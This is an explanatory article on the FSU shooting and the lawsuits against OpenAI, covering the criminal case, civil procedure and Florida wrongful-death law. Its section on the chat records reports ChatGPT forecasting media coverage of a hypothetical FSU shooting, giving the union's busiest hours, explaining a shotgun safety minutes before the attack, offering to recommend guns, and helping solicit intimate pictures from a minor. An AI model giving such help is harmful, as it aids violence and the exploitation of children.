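# The Morales family's case against OpenAI over the 2025 Florida State University shooting

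## The shooting at Florida State University and the case against Phoenix Ikner

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two men and wounded five other people at Florida State University (FSU), a public university in Tallahassee. One of the dead was Robert Morales, who worked in campus dining. In April 2026, lawyers for the Morales family announced that they would sue OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and said the accused gunman had been in constant communication with the chatbot. Other people hurt by the shooting have sued OpenAI, and so has the state of Florida. The accused gunman is Phoenix Ikner, an FSU student who was 20 at the time. He has pleaded not guilty and has not stood trial, so the claims police and prosecutors make about him are unproven, though many of them rest on video.

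### April 17, 2025

The fullest account of the attack comes from a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears the prosecution's evidence in private and decides whether to bring charges. The defense takes no part, and a grand jury needs far less proof to bring charges than a trial jury needs to convict. The grand jurors reviewed body-camera footage, campus surveillance and witnesses' recordings, according to WLRN (2025), a Florida public radio station.

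According to a timeline the City of Tallahassee published the next day, Ikner arrived at an FSU parking garage at about 11 a.m., got in and out of his vehicle over most of an hour, and left at 11:51. FOX 35 Orlando's *FSU police officer shot school shooting suspect while 'straddling' his motorcycle* gives the grand jury's account of what followed, with times to the second. The grand jury found that Ikner parked an orange Hummer at 11:57 near the Student Union, a building with food outlets and shops. He got out with a shotgun and pointed it at a student, but it did not fire. He went back for a .45-caliber handgun and began shooting at 11:57:24, hitting two people. About a minute later he ran into the building and out through its west doors, where he shot Tiru Chabba, a food-service executive, and then came back and shot him again. He fired at a group outside the bookstore, then went back inside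 toward the food court. There, at 11:59:42, he shot Morales, then shot him again on the ground.

An FSU police officer, Cody Poppell, had meanwhile ridden his motorcycle up the sidewalks toward the gunfire. He came out beside the Student Union, saw the gunman firing at someone running away, and shot several times from the motorcycle. One bullet struck Ikner in the face at 12:00:27, and officers arrested him where he fell. The attack had lasted three minutes and three seconds. Nobody outside the campus could have done much to stop it once it had begun, so the suits against OpenAI concern the time before 11:57.

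Both guns came from the home of Ikner's father and stepmother. His stepmother is a deputy in the Leon County Sheriff's Office, and the handgun was her former service weapon, which she had bought when the office issued new ones. The grand jury identified no motive. It concluded that Ikner acted alone, that he chose his victims at random, and that there had been no early warning. It found no record of threats or of a mental health referral at the local school district, Tallahassee State College or FSU. The plaintiffs in the later suits argue that Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT did contain a warning.

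### The victims and the count of the wounded

Neither Morales nor Chabba was a student. Morales, 57, had worked in the university's dining service since 2015 and was also an assistant football coach at a Tallahassee high school. Martin (2026), in the Associated Press report *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, described him as a campus dining coordinator, while other accounts call him the campus dining director. Chabba, 45, was a father of two from Greenville, South Carolina, and a regional vice president of Aramark Collegiate Hospitality, which runs food services for universities.

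News reports put the number of wounded at five or six. Police chief Lawrence Revell said on the evening of the shooting that gunfire had injured five people and that another had been hurt while trying to run away (City of Tallahassee, *Statement from Chief Revell*, 2025). The count of six includes that person. Neither figure matches the seven counts of attempted murder.

The charges count something else, since attempted murder depends on whom the attacker tried to kill and a victim may escape without a scratch. In the arrest affidavit, the City of Tallahassee's *Probable Cause Template*, police identified the victims by their initials. Seven of them survived: the five with gunshot wounds and two whom no bullet hit. One of the two was the student at whom Ikner allegedly aimed the shotgun, and the other was a woman he allegedly shot at as she fled through the food court. The person hurt while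 running away does not figure among the seven. (The affidavit and the published grand jury timeline also disagree about the bookstore, where police counted three people hit and the timeline has one. Three is probably right, because with the two people shot at the start it makes five.)

### The prosecution

Ikner left the hospital on May 12, 2025, after several operations. A judge denied him bond the next day. On May 14 the grand jury indicted him on two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder with a firearm, as the Tallahassee television station WTXL reported in *Grand jury indicts FSU shooting suspect on murder, attempted murder charges* (2025). The authorities hold him in neighboring Wakulla County, as is standard when an inmate is related to a Leon County deputy. In June 2025 prosecutors announced they would seek the death penalty.

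The trial date has moved three times. Circuit Judge Lance Neff first set it for November 3, 2025. At the time, State Attorney Jack Campbell, the chief prosecutor for the Tallahassee area, told the public broadcaster WFSU that he would not mind a later date because he wanted the defense to be prepared (Sutherland, 2025). In September the public defender reported a conflict of interest, and Neff chose March 30, 2026, according to the public station WUSF (2025). Ikner's new lawyer, Blake Johnson, soon asked for more time because his office had four death penalty cases to prepare for 2026, and jury selection in one of them overlapped with Ikner's trial dates. The evidence also included more than 200 witnesses and thousands of hours of video. On October 1, Neff agreed to move the start to October 19, 2026, as WTXL reported in *Judge grants motion to delay trial of suspected FSU shooter* (2025).

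By May 2026, when Ikner first appeared in court in person, that date was in doubt too. Campbell wanted the defense to name its expert witnesses, such as mental health professionals, so that he could find his own. Johnson replied that the proposed deadlines were "virtually impossible" to meet. His reasons included Ikner's alleged conversations with a chatbot and the Florida attorney general's criminal investigation of OpenAI, according to WUWF's *The accused gunman in last year's FSU shooting made his first in-person court appearance*, a WFSU report of the hearing. So the chat records were complicating the criminal case before any civil court had ruled on them. Neff was unmoved, and told Johnson that a defendant has a right to a fair trial but not to a perfect one. ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect appears in court for first time* reports that he also asked what dozens of eyewitnesses could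 add to events on videotape. The lawyers also said that Ikner has ties to Norway and that some witnesses might have to testify there.

In August 2026 the defense obtained the delay it had sought, and the trial is now due to begin on June 8, 2027. That date had not changed as of early December 2026. Campbell told WTXL that the defense still had many issues to work through, including Ikner's mental status, and that his office would need time to respond to any new expert opinion. In a death penalty case, a defendant's mental condition can bear on whether he is fit to stand trial, whether he was legally insane at the time of the crime, and whether the jury recommends death. Campbell added that he preferred a delay now to problems on appeal later. He expects the trial to last up to three weeks.

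A judge in the civil cases may well have to rule on whether OpenAI can be liable for the shooting before any jury has decided whether Ikner carried it out.

### ChatGPT in the spring of 2025

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. OpenAI trained the model further to give useful answers and refuse some requests. Unlike a search engine, which points users to pages other people wrote, ChatGPT composes a new reply each time, even when the facts in it are available elsewhere. In the spring of 2025 the default model was GPT-4o, introduced in May 2024. Paying subscribers could choose other models, and free users moved to a smaller one once they reached a usage limit. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with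 newer models, so the suits concern a version that most people no longer use.

### How a civil suit proceeds

Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, filed a complaint against OpenAI in federal court on May 10, 2026. In the United States, a complaint opens a civil suit and sets out what the plaintiff (the person suing) says the defendant did and why the law provides a remedy. Joshi alleges, among other things, that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate a user's plan. An OpenAI spokesman denied wrongdoing and told Martin that ChatGPT had given factual responses that anyone could find in public sources. No court has yet tested the allegations in the complaint.

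The defendant will often respond with a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to end the suit early because the law gives no remedy even if every alleged fact is true. Suppose a diner sues a restaurant because the waiter was rude. The judge assumes the waiter was rude and dismisses the case because the law does not make restaurants pay for rudeness. If the diner instead alleges that the kitchen served spoiled fish and made him ill, the suit goes ahead, although the fish may turn out to have been fresh. A plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss has therefore shown only that a court can hear the claim. The motion still matters a great deal to a company in OpenAI's position, because winning it usually spares the company from handing over most of its internal records.

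If the suit survives, the two sides gather evidence in what is called discovery. Each can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. In the case of the fish, the restaurant would have to produce its delivery receipts and refrigerator logs, and the diner his medical records. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. For example, the case would not need a trial if the receipts showed that the diner ate somewhere else that night.

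The remaining claims go to trial, where a jury (or a judge sitting alone) hears the witnesses and decides whom to believe. For example, the diner's doctor might blame the fish, while the restaurant's expert blames a virus. Many suits never reach trial because the parties can settle at any stage.

A civil suit in the federal court in Tallahassee can take more than a year to reach trial. In an unrelated case, two Muslim civil rights organizations sued Florida's governor there in December 2025. Judge Mark Walker (2026) set out the schedule in an *Order Granting Joint Motion to Continue Discovery and Dispositive Motion Deadlines*. Discovery was to close on October 26, 2026, motions for summary judgment were due by November 16, and the parties had to finish mediation, a supervised attempt to settle, by November 23. The trial was to follow on March 15, 2027, about 15 months after the suit began.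 At the same pace, a suit filed in the summer of 2026 would reach trial in the autumn of 2027.

### Civil and criminal liability

The case against Ikner is criminal, so it follows different rules from the Morales family's civil case. In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and a convicted person can be punished with prison or, in Florida, death. A civil case is brought by a private person or a public body, who usually has to show only that their claims are more likely true than not. The usual remedy is money to compensate for the loss, and courts sometimes add punitive damages to punish the defendant.

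Criminal and civil cases over the same death can have opposite results. In 1995 a California jury acquitted the former football player O. J. Simpson of murdering Nicole Brown Simpson and Ronald Goldman. Their families also sued him, and in 1997 a second jury, applying the lower standard of proof used in civil cases, found him liable and awarded $33.5 million in damages.

The Florida cases have different defendants as well as different standards. Ikner faces trial for murder, while the families want OpenAI to pay for its own alleged part in the shooting. The law allows more than one party to be responsible for the same death. A conviction would establish that Ikner fired the shots, but not that OpenAI owed anything to the people he hit.

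## The Morales family's announced lawsuit

Ryan Hobbs and Dean LeBoeuf of the Tallahassee firm Brooks, LeBoeuf, Foster, Gwartney & Hobbs represent the Morales family. In 2025 the firm announced that Morales's family and estate had hired it, and LeBoeuf spoke of "holding the appropriate parties accountable" without naming them. On April 6, 2026, the two lawyers told local news outlets that they would "very soon" sue ChatGPT "and its ownership structure".

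### What the lawyers alleged

WTXL's *Attorneys for Florida State University shooting victim to file lawsuit against ChatGPT* quotes a statement in which the lawyers said they had "been advised" that the gunman was in constant communication with ChatGPT before the attack. They also suspected that the chatbot "may have advised the shooter" on how to carry it out. A complaint would have to be firmer than these claims, because it must allege facts that would make OpenAI liable if true.

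Hobbs and LeBoeuf did not say who had advised them, although Hoodline's *FSU Student Union Shooting* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, credits investigators. The criminal case is a plausible source. Prosecutors had listed more than 270 OpenAI photos and ChatGPT conversations as exhibits in a filing dated July 31, 2025, according to WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim*, a report by the Tallahassee station WCTV. WCTV also obtained the chat records from the State Attorney's Office.

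Later that week, in an interview for WTXL's *WITHIN 30 DAYS, HOPEFULLY LESS*, LeBoeuf said that ChatGPT had "befriended" Ikner and worked on developing a relationship with him. When the conversation moved on to mass shootings, he said, it "did nothing to try and dissuade him". This accusation was firmer than the one on April 6, when the lawyers suspected ChatGPT of telling the gunman how to carry out the attack. LeBoeuf now also blamed it for failing to object. The difference could matter in court, since American law is more reluctant to impose liability for a failure to act than for a harmful act.

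The lawyers were also vague about whom they would sue. ChatGPT is a product and cannot be sued, so a complaint would have to name companies or people. "Ownership structure" may mean the group of companies through which OpenAI operates. Tiru Chabba's widow named eleven of them, along with Ikner, in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, the suit over his death. The phrase could also include investors. MCAC's *Lawsuit planned against ChatGPT over alleged link to accused FSU gunman*, a summary of a Tallahassee Democrat story, notes that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest single investor. However, Hobbs and LeBoeuf did not mention Microsoft in their statement, and investors are not normally liable for the actions of a company they partly own.

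### OpenAI's first response

OpenAI replied with a statement, which WBBJ published in full. The company expressed sympathy for everyone affected. It said that "after learning of the incident in late April 2025" it identified an account it believed to be the suspect's, "proactively shared this information with law enforcement" and cooperated with the authorities. It added that it builds ChatGPT to understand people's intent and respond safely, and that it keeps improving the technology.

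According to its statement, OpenAI identified the account after the shooting. The company did not say whether its software had flagged any of Ikner's messages before then, whether any employee had read them, or when it contacted the police. The only date in the statement, "late April 2025," seems to refer to when the company learned of the shooting. "Proactively" suggests that OpenAI contacted the police before they contacted it, but a report made after the shooting could only have helped the investigation.

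OpenAI did not dispute the lawyers' suspicion at this stage. It gave WPTV the same statement that week in response to the release of the chat records. By the time Chabba's widow sued in May, OpenAI was rejecting the accusation. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting* (2026).

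### No complaint so far

In the interview with WTXL, LeBoeuf expected to file "within 30 days, hopefully less", or by about May 10. News coverage up to early December 2026 contains no report of a Morales complaint. Chabba's widow filed her suit on May 10. On May 11 Observer Local News reported only that Hobbs and LeBoeuf had been preparing a suit in April. In June, WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* counted more than 20 suits against the company, including one by the family of a person killed at FSU. On August 27, WTXL's *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026) listed the suits over the shooting, which were brought by the Chabba family and three wounded students: Elizabeth Mall, Madison Askins and Reese Gourley.

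Law360's October article *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* is almost certainly about Vandana Joshi, Chabba's widow, rather than Betty Morales, Robert's widow. It concerns a woman whose husband died at FSU and who was answering OpenAI's free speech argument in federal court. That description fits both women, but Joshi is the only widow known to have sued.

The family may have acted without any public report of it. It could have filed in a state court without telling reporters, settled privately with OpenAI, or signed a tolling agreement, a contract in which a possible defendant agrees not to count the time the two sides spend in talks toward the filing deadline. A settlement or tolling agreement would not necessarily appear in court records.

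Some early coverage treated the planned lawsuit as if it had already been filed. LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victims to Sue ChatGPT* (2026) has a correct headline, but its text says that the family's lawsuit "was filed". It adds that the lawyers waited about a year to sue because their clients needed time to grieve. This looks like a misreading of the 2025 announcement, in which the firm said it had waited to announce that the family had hired it because the family was grieving. WCTV referred to a "pending lawsuit", a phrase that lawyers normally use for a case already in court. Readers who searched for the complaint after these reports would have found the Chabba family's.

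### Who may sue for a death in Florida, and until when

Under Florida's Wrongful Death Act, the personal representative of the estate, usually an executor or someone a court appoints, brings a single suit for all the relatives. Joshi sued in that role. In the Morales case, the representative may well be Betty Morales, though the lawyers have not said publicly who it is.

Under the Act, survivors are the dead person's spouse, children and parents, as well as any other blood relatives and adoptive brothers and sisters who depended on the person for support or services. Each survivor can recover the value of the lost support and services. The spouse can also recover for lost companionship and for mental pain and suffering. Children can recover for mental pain and for the loss of a parent's companionship and guidance, but they must be under 25 if the other parent is alive. The Moraleses' daughter,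 who was to receive four semesters of university tuition in a settlement with FSU, may qualify. Parents of an adult can claim for mental pain only if there are no other survivors.

The estate has its own, smaller claim. It can recover medical and funeral bills it had to pay, along with "net accumulations," the Act's term for the savings the dead person would probably have built up and left behind. For example, if a worker would have saved $5,000 a year for ten more years, the estate could claim that $50,000, less an adjustment for receiving it early. Neither the estate nor the family can recover for the victim's own pain before he died. Punitive damages are available only with clear and convincing evidence of gross negligence or intentional misconduct, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases.

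The personal representative has two years from the death to sue, which for Morales means until Saturday, April 17, 2027. Court rules would probably extend the deadline to Monday, April 19, though a careful lawyer would not rely on that. Florida sets no deadline for suits against a person who caused the death by murder or manslaughter, so the family could sue Ikner at any time, but this exception does not cover companies.

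Ikner's trial is due to start on June 8, 2027, seven weeks after the deadline, so the family cannot wait for a verdict before deciding whether to sue OpenAI unless the company agrees to extend the deadline. But the family can wait a few more months to see how the other cases go. If a judge rules on OpenAI's objections to the Chabba suit before April, Hobbs and LeBoeuf can draft their complaint to account for the ruling. This is only one possible reason for the delay, which they do not seem to have explained publicly.

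Suing Ikner alongside OpenAI would also probably put the family's case in a Florida state court, before a different judge from the one hearing the other families' claims. Federal courts generally take suits based on state law only when no plaintiff is a citizen of the same state as any defendant, and an estate takes the citizenship of the person who died. Morales lived in Florida, so his estate and Ikner would both be Florida citizens. Chabba's widow could name Ikner and still sue in federal court because Chabba lived in South Carolina.

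### The notice to the sheriff's office

Trellis' *Lawsuit Planned Against ChatGPT Over Florida State Shooting* reports that Betty Morales had already settled out of court with two other parties. FSU agreed to pay $100,000 as well as the tuition, and the Ikner family's home insurer agreed to pay $305,000. In Florida, a settlement with one party does not release others who may be liable for the same death, so neither agreement prevents a suit against OpenAI.

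The firm has also raised a possible claim against the Leon County Sheriff's Office, where Ikner's stepmother was a deputy. It sent the office a letter in September 2025, according to The Western Journal's *Lawyer Claims ChatGPT Helped Alleged Attacker Plan Last Year's Florida State Shooting*, which credits WCTV. Florida law requires such written notice before a claimant sues a public agency, and the agency then has up to six months to respond.

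The firm argued in the letter that the office's handling of Ikner "was at least part of the cause of the murder". The lawyers wrote that he had access to guns at home and sat on the sheriff's youth advisory council, where they allege he learned to use firearms. They added that the office should have recognized he was "not mentally stable and should not be around guns".

There is little public evidence for the firearms training. On the day of the shooting, Sheriff Walt McNeil said that Ikner had "engaged in a number of training programs that we have", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported, but he did not say in those remarks that any of them involved guns. His office later told Fox News that the council was a forum where young people could raise concerns about crime and safety, that Ikner had no other official involvement with the office, and that his family had taught him about firearm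 safety. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the office's records of its youth programs could show which is right. According to Hoodline, the lawyers have complained that they received little documentation of any written internal review after the shooting. They also see a possible conflict of interest, because the office would be examining its dealings with a deputy's stepson.

The handgun is a separate matter because Ikner's stepmother owned it privately by the time of the shooting. According to Trellis, the grand jury found no evidence that anyone had knowingly helped Ikner get it. She could still have been negligent in how she stored the gun, since negligence does not require knowing what will follow. But a claim about storage in the home would be mainly against the household, whose insurer has already paid.

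In April 2026 Hobbs said that the firm had not decided whether to sue the sheriff's office. Such a suit would involve less money than one against OpenAI. At the time of the shooting, a public body in Florida could pay no more than $200,000 to one claimant, and $300,000 in total over one incident, unless the legislature approved more. Claims for compensation against private companies have no such cap.

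If the family sues OpenAI, the company's lawyers could use the letter to argue that even the Moraleses blame others for the shooting. Hobbs and LeBoeuf could answer that they wrote "at least part of the cause", and that a death can have more than one cause.

### Whether the suit would be among the first

Trellis wrote in its report on the announcement that the suit could become one of the first in the United States to link AI to a mass shooting. This was a reasonable forecast in early April 2026. The parents of a 16-year-old in California had sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide, and a suit over a killing in Greenwich, Connecticut, had followed in December, but neither case involved a mass shooting. The family of a girl critically wounded in the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had sued in March 2026, but in Canada. If Hobbs and LeBoeuf had filed in the week of their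 announcement, theirs might have been the first American suit of its kind.

Since the Morales family announced its plan to sue, other plaintiffs have filed first. When Joshi sued in May, Insurance Journal's *Family of FSU Mass Shooting Victim Sues OpenAI* (2026) described her suit as at least the second in the country to accuse OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting. Families from Tumbler Ridge had filed seven complaints in April, and survivors of the shooting there filed 30 more around the start of September, according to Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*. With the four from FSU, that makes at least 41 suits over the two shootings. A Morales complaint would come after all of them but would be only the second over a death at FSU.

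## What the ChatGPT records show

Any complaint the Morales family files will draw on the same evidence as the suits already in court. The chat records contain more than 13,000 messages between Ikner's account and ChatGPT, from March 2024 to 11:54 a.m. on April 17, 2025, three minutes before the shooting.

### The release of the records

Prosecutors gathered the messages for the murder case. State Attorney Jack Campbell would not discuss their content, but in WTXL's *ChatGPT records give insight into mind of alleged gunman* he compared reading a suspect's AI conversations to reading a diary. He said his office uses warrants, subpoenas and other methods that judges have approved. In Florida, evidence that prosecutors hand to the defense generally becomes a public record, so journalists could read the messages before any trial.

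The Tallahassee station WCTV was the first to report on the ChatGPT records, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026). The Florida Phoenix, a nonprofit news site, also got them from the State Attorney's Office, and Orlando Weekly carried its account. The Orlando station WKMG filed a public records request and described the results in *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026). The New York Times made its own request, Mazzei reported in *Criminal inquiry into ChatGPT after claims chatbot advised university shooter suspect*. Mother Jones (2026) obtained the records too. These accounts agree on nearly everything except the order of some questions on the last morning.

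The 13,000 messages over about 13 months average roughly 33 a day. If that count includes ChatGPT's replies, as it seems to, Ikner wrote 16 or 17 messages a day. The Morales lawyers' phrase "constant communication" is therefore not much of an exaggeration.

The press has also reported much smaller numbers. The prosecutors' exhibit list includes more than 270 OpenAI items. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, an NPR report, mentioned more than 200 AI messages in evidence. Both figures seem to count exhibits, not individual messages. One exhibit can be an entire conversation with dozens of messages, so 270 exhibits could cover most of the record or only a selection. No jury has seen any of them yet.

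### Everyday use

Ikner asked ChatGPT almost daily about homework, relationships, clothes, haircuts and losing weight, according to Orlando Weekly. Several times a month he uploaded pictures of himself or his clothes and asked whether he looked fat or ugly, or what he should wear. ChatGPT drafted messages for him to send to girls he liked. He also asked about exercise and video games, and WKMG found that he once asked ChatGPT to compare him with the hero of *Dead Space*, a science-fiction horror game. *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* alleges that ChatGPT helped him decide to go to FSU.

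This material matters to the dispute because it gave ChatGPT a good deal of information about Ikner, including where he studied, and because any person or software would have had to notice the alarming messages among it. The excerpts in news reports and complaints look so ominous partly because people who knew about the shooting picked them out of thousands of others.

### Distress and extremism

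Ikner had been making suicidal remarks to ChatGPT since late March 2024. He called himself an "incel", short for "involuntarily celibate", and said that women hated him, though Orlando Weekly found that he directed most of his anger at men. He asked how police investigate suicides and how FSU handles them. According to the Joshi complaint, he also asked whether a suicide would make the news in Tallahassee, and whether an FSU student's would. *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed by one of the wounded students, argues that ChatGPT should have connected these questions with his isolation and interest in notoriety.

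WKMG reported that ChatGPT responded to his distress by telling him that it could not diagnose him, describing the symptoms of depression and suggesting that he see a counselor. At other times its replies read more like web search results. *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* counts only two replies that directed him to a suicide hotline, a low number for someone who had raised the subject for over a year. WBBJ, in its WCTV report, says that ChatGPT mentioned the 988 crisis line at least once.

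He asked political questions as well as personal ones. He identified with fascists and repeatedly asked what would have happened if the Confederacy had won the Civil War or Germany the Second World War. He asked at least three times about Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people when he bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Nearly a year before the shooting, he wrote, "What if Timothy McVeigh was right?" A couple of months later he asked how the American Revolution differed from modern terrorism, and he asked about McVeigh again in August and October. According to the two complaints, he also asked about the attempts to assassinate Donald Trump.

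In March 2025, Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT shifted toward schools. WKMG reports that he asked what terrorism is and how it relates to mass shootings, then asked about the attacks at Columbine High School in 1999 and Virginia Tech in 2007, including whether the gunmen counted as terrorists. According to the complaints, he also discussed the 2014 shooting at FSU's library.

In *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, a commentary for the libertarian magazine Reason, Brown (2026) argued that such questions have innocent explanations, because most people who think about suicide never attack anyone and plenty of people want to read about assassins or school shootings. This is right about each question alone but less persuasive about all of them together, and the records from the last morning are even harder to explain this way.

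### The last day

On the evening of April 16, Ikner told ChatGPT that he believed God had given up on him. He made more suicidal remarks the next morning. WKMG reports that he asked what the point of life was when everyone saw him as a bug, and that ChatGPT tried to console him. Then he asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU.

ChatGPT began its answer two seconds later. It predicted a lockdown, live news coverage, condolences from the president, arguments over gun policy and vigils on campus. According to *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation*, it ended by offering to say more about the reaction in Florida or among students and faculty.

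Ikner asked when the last school shooting had happened, and ChatGPT told him it was two days earlier. He also asked why it had not been on television. At 9:27 he asked how many victims it usually takes to attract the media, and ChatGPT gave him rough figures and some other factors. About a minute later he asked whether a shooting of a certain size at FSU would be enough, and ChatGPT replied that it would almost certainly receive national coverage.

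Most of his other questions that morning have no published times. He asked what had happened to other mass shooters, whether most school shooters are convicted, and whether Florida has a maximum security prison. He asked about his shotgun and a Glock handgun. He asked when the FSU student union was busiest, and ChatGPT's answer was weekday lunchtimes, between 11:30 a.m. and 1:30 p.m.

At 11:54 he asked how to take the safety off the shotgun. ChatGPT explained, and offered to adapt the answer if his shotgun was a different model. According to the city's timeline, he left the parking garage at 11:51, and according to the grand jury, he parked beside the Student Union at 11:57, so he sent the message after leaving the garage and before parking at the Union. Those times do not support the Joshi complaint's allegation that he consulted ChatGPT about the shotgun after he parked.

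WKMG and WTXL describe the question about the student union as his last. The question about the gun's safety was more likely his last, because Orlando Weekly gives the time of the message and WCTV also places it three minutes before the shooting. ChatGPT keeps conversations separate, so the student union question may have been the last in one of them.

### Facts, forecasts and offers

Some of these answers were facts that are easy to look up, such as the busy hours of a campus building, the existence of maximum security prisons and the conviction of past gunmen. An FSU student could have guessed that a building full of food outlets would be crowded at lunchtime.

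The answers about public reaction and media coverage were a little different because ChatGPT combined public knowledge about earlier shootings into a forecast for a hypothetical attack at a named university. A search engine would have returned articles about other attacks and left Ikner to draw his own conclusions.

Most of ChatGPT's answers about guns were the kind found in an owner's manual. Ikner uploaded photos of the weapons and ammunition, and ChatGPT identified them and explained how they worked, according to the complaint in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*. That complaint calls the handgun a 9mm Glock, while the grand jury described a .45-caliber handgun, so either the complaint is mistaken or ChatGPT misidentified the gun. Both complaints also allege that ChatGPT discussed how deadly certain wounds and ammunition would be. If so, those answers were much worse, because they went beyond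 how to operate a gun to what it does to a person.

In one of the published excerpts, Ikner asked whether he could load pistol ammunition into the shotgun, and ChatGPT warned him that this was dangerous. According to the complaints, it also mentioned a product that might get around the problem. ChatGPT then asked what he planned to use it for and offered to recommend the right kind of gun or ammunition. News accounts do not include a reply from Ikner.

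This is the only known occasion on which ChatGPT asked about Ikner's purpose, and it did so while offering to help him choose a gun. Its answers about public reaction, media coverage at FSU and the shotgun's safety also ended with offers of more help, so this offer looks routine rather than a response to anything particular about Ikner. But the plaintiffs can still object to a model that routinely offers more help, even with choosing a gun, regardless of what the user has been asking about.

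The question about ammunition also suggests that Ikner knew little about shotguns. This helps the plaintiffs who say he relied on ChatGPT. It fits less well with the Morales lawyers' allegation, in a letter to the sheriff's office, that he learned to use firearms through the sheriff's youth council.

ChatGPT sometimes refused Ikner's requests. It broke off a sexual role-play about a student he knew when he took it further, and it declined to diagnose him. No published account describes a refusal to answer a question about guns, school shootings or FSU. WCTV found no sign that ChatGPT confronted him about his suicidal thoughts or his questions about the campus and the two guns.

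### Whether Ikner stated a plan

No newsroom that read the records has reported a message in which Ikner told ChatGPT that he intended to shoot anyone. The Joshi and Askins complaints do not quote one either, though they quote other exchanges at length and a stated plan would have been the best evidence in either complaint. The 13,000 messages may include one that has not been reported, but this seems unlikely.

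The plaintiffs therefore rely on the conversations as a whole, which *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* alleges would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that Ikner was contemplating an imminent attack. OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing in part that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Brown points out that Ikner may have asked his questions in separate sessions, and that ChatGPT may not have had the earlier ones available when he asked the later ones.

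Within a single conversation, ChatGPT's language model receives the earlier messages with each new one, up to a limit, so it can take them into account. It receives information from other conversations only through a separate memory feature. According to *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation*, OpenAI introduced that feature around 2024 and turned it on by default.

In Ikner's case the feature seems to have worked inconsistently. A few days before the shooting, ChatGPT recalled that he had recently become a Christian. He had also told it about an online relationship with a 15-year-old girl, and it had told him this was illegal. But when he later mentioned an online girlfriend, who appears to have been the same girl, ChatGPT helped him ask her for intimate pictures. Orlando Weekly concluded that ChatGPT had either forgotten her age or mistaken her for someone else.

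Brown's objection is therefore fair for the 2024 questions about McVeigh, but weaker for the last morning. In under three hours, Ikner's messages went from despair to questions about a shooting at FSU, the number of victims, the busiest time at the student union and how to operate two guns. If most of those messages were in one conversation, the model had the earlier ones as input when it produced the later answers. The published accounts do not show how he divided his questions between conversations, but the full records probably would.

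A human reader could have found the sequence of messages alarming even without a stated plan. Why no one at OpenAI intervened is a separate question that depends on the company's threat-detection systems as well as the model's replies.

### "Significant advice" or "factual responses"

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI on April 21, 2026. Prosecutors had already conducted an "initial review" of the messages, according to his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. Uthmeier said the messages suggested that ChatGPT had "offered significant advice to the shooter". OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had "provided factual responses to questions", and said so again when Joshi sued in May.

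Uthmeier said that ChatGPT had advised the gunman on what type of gun to use, which ammunition went with it and whether it would be useful at short range, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Florida attorney general alleges ChatGPT advised FSU campus shooter* (2026). He said that ChatGPT had also advised the gunman on what time of day and where on campus he would encounter more people.

The published messages support only part of this list. Ikner did ask about ammunition and about a gun's power at short range, and ChatGPT seems to have answered. It offered to recommend a gun, but no excerpt shows it choosing one, and the weapons came from Ikner's home. Ikner himself named the student union when he asked when it was busiest, and ChatGPT gave him the hours. His question did not mention a shooting. Prosecutors may have seen messages that reporters have not quoted, but on the available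 evidence Uthmeier made the replies sound more deliberate than they were.

Bakari Sellers, the Chabba family's lawyer, said of Ikner and ChatGPT that "they planned this shooting together", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit against OpenAI details ChatGPT's alleged role in FSU shooting*. The record offers little support for this, since Ikner apparently never mentioned a plan to ChatGPT. The Joshi complaint also alleges that ChatGPT helped convince Ikner that violence can be necessary to bring about change, but the exchanges it quotes don't show this.

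OpenAI's description also has gaps. It fits the answers about the student union's hours and the prisons well enough, but ChatGPT's offer to recommend a gun was not a factual response to a question, because Ikner had not asked for a recommendation. A factual answer can also be advice. A pharmacist who tells a customer how many pills to take is stating a fact, but it is also advice because the pharmacist knows what the customer wants to do.

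On this test, ChatGPT mostly informed Ikner rather than advised him, because he never told it why he wanted the information. Brown reaches the same conclusion, which seems right for most of the published answers. The offer to recommend a gun comes closest to advice. The forecast about media coverage at FSU comes next, because by then his questions suggested a purpose. Neither side's phrase accurately describes the whole record.

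### What Ikner would have done without ChatGPT

The Askins complaint alleges that Ikner "would have been unable to carry out" the attack without ChatGPT. Brown calls that kind of claim silly, arguing that a basic internet search would have given Ikner the same information. The chat records cannot prove either of them right, because they don't show what Ikner would have done without ChatGPT.

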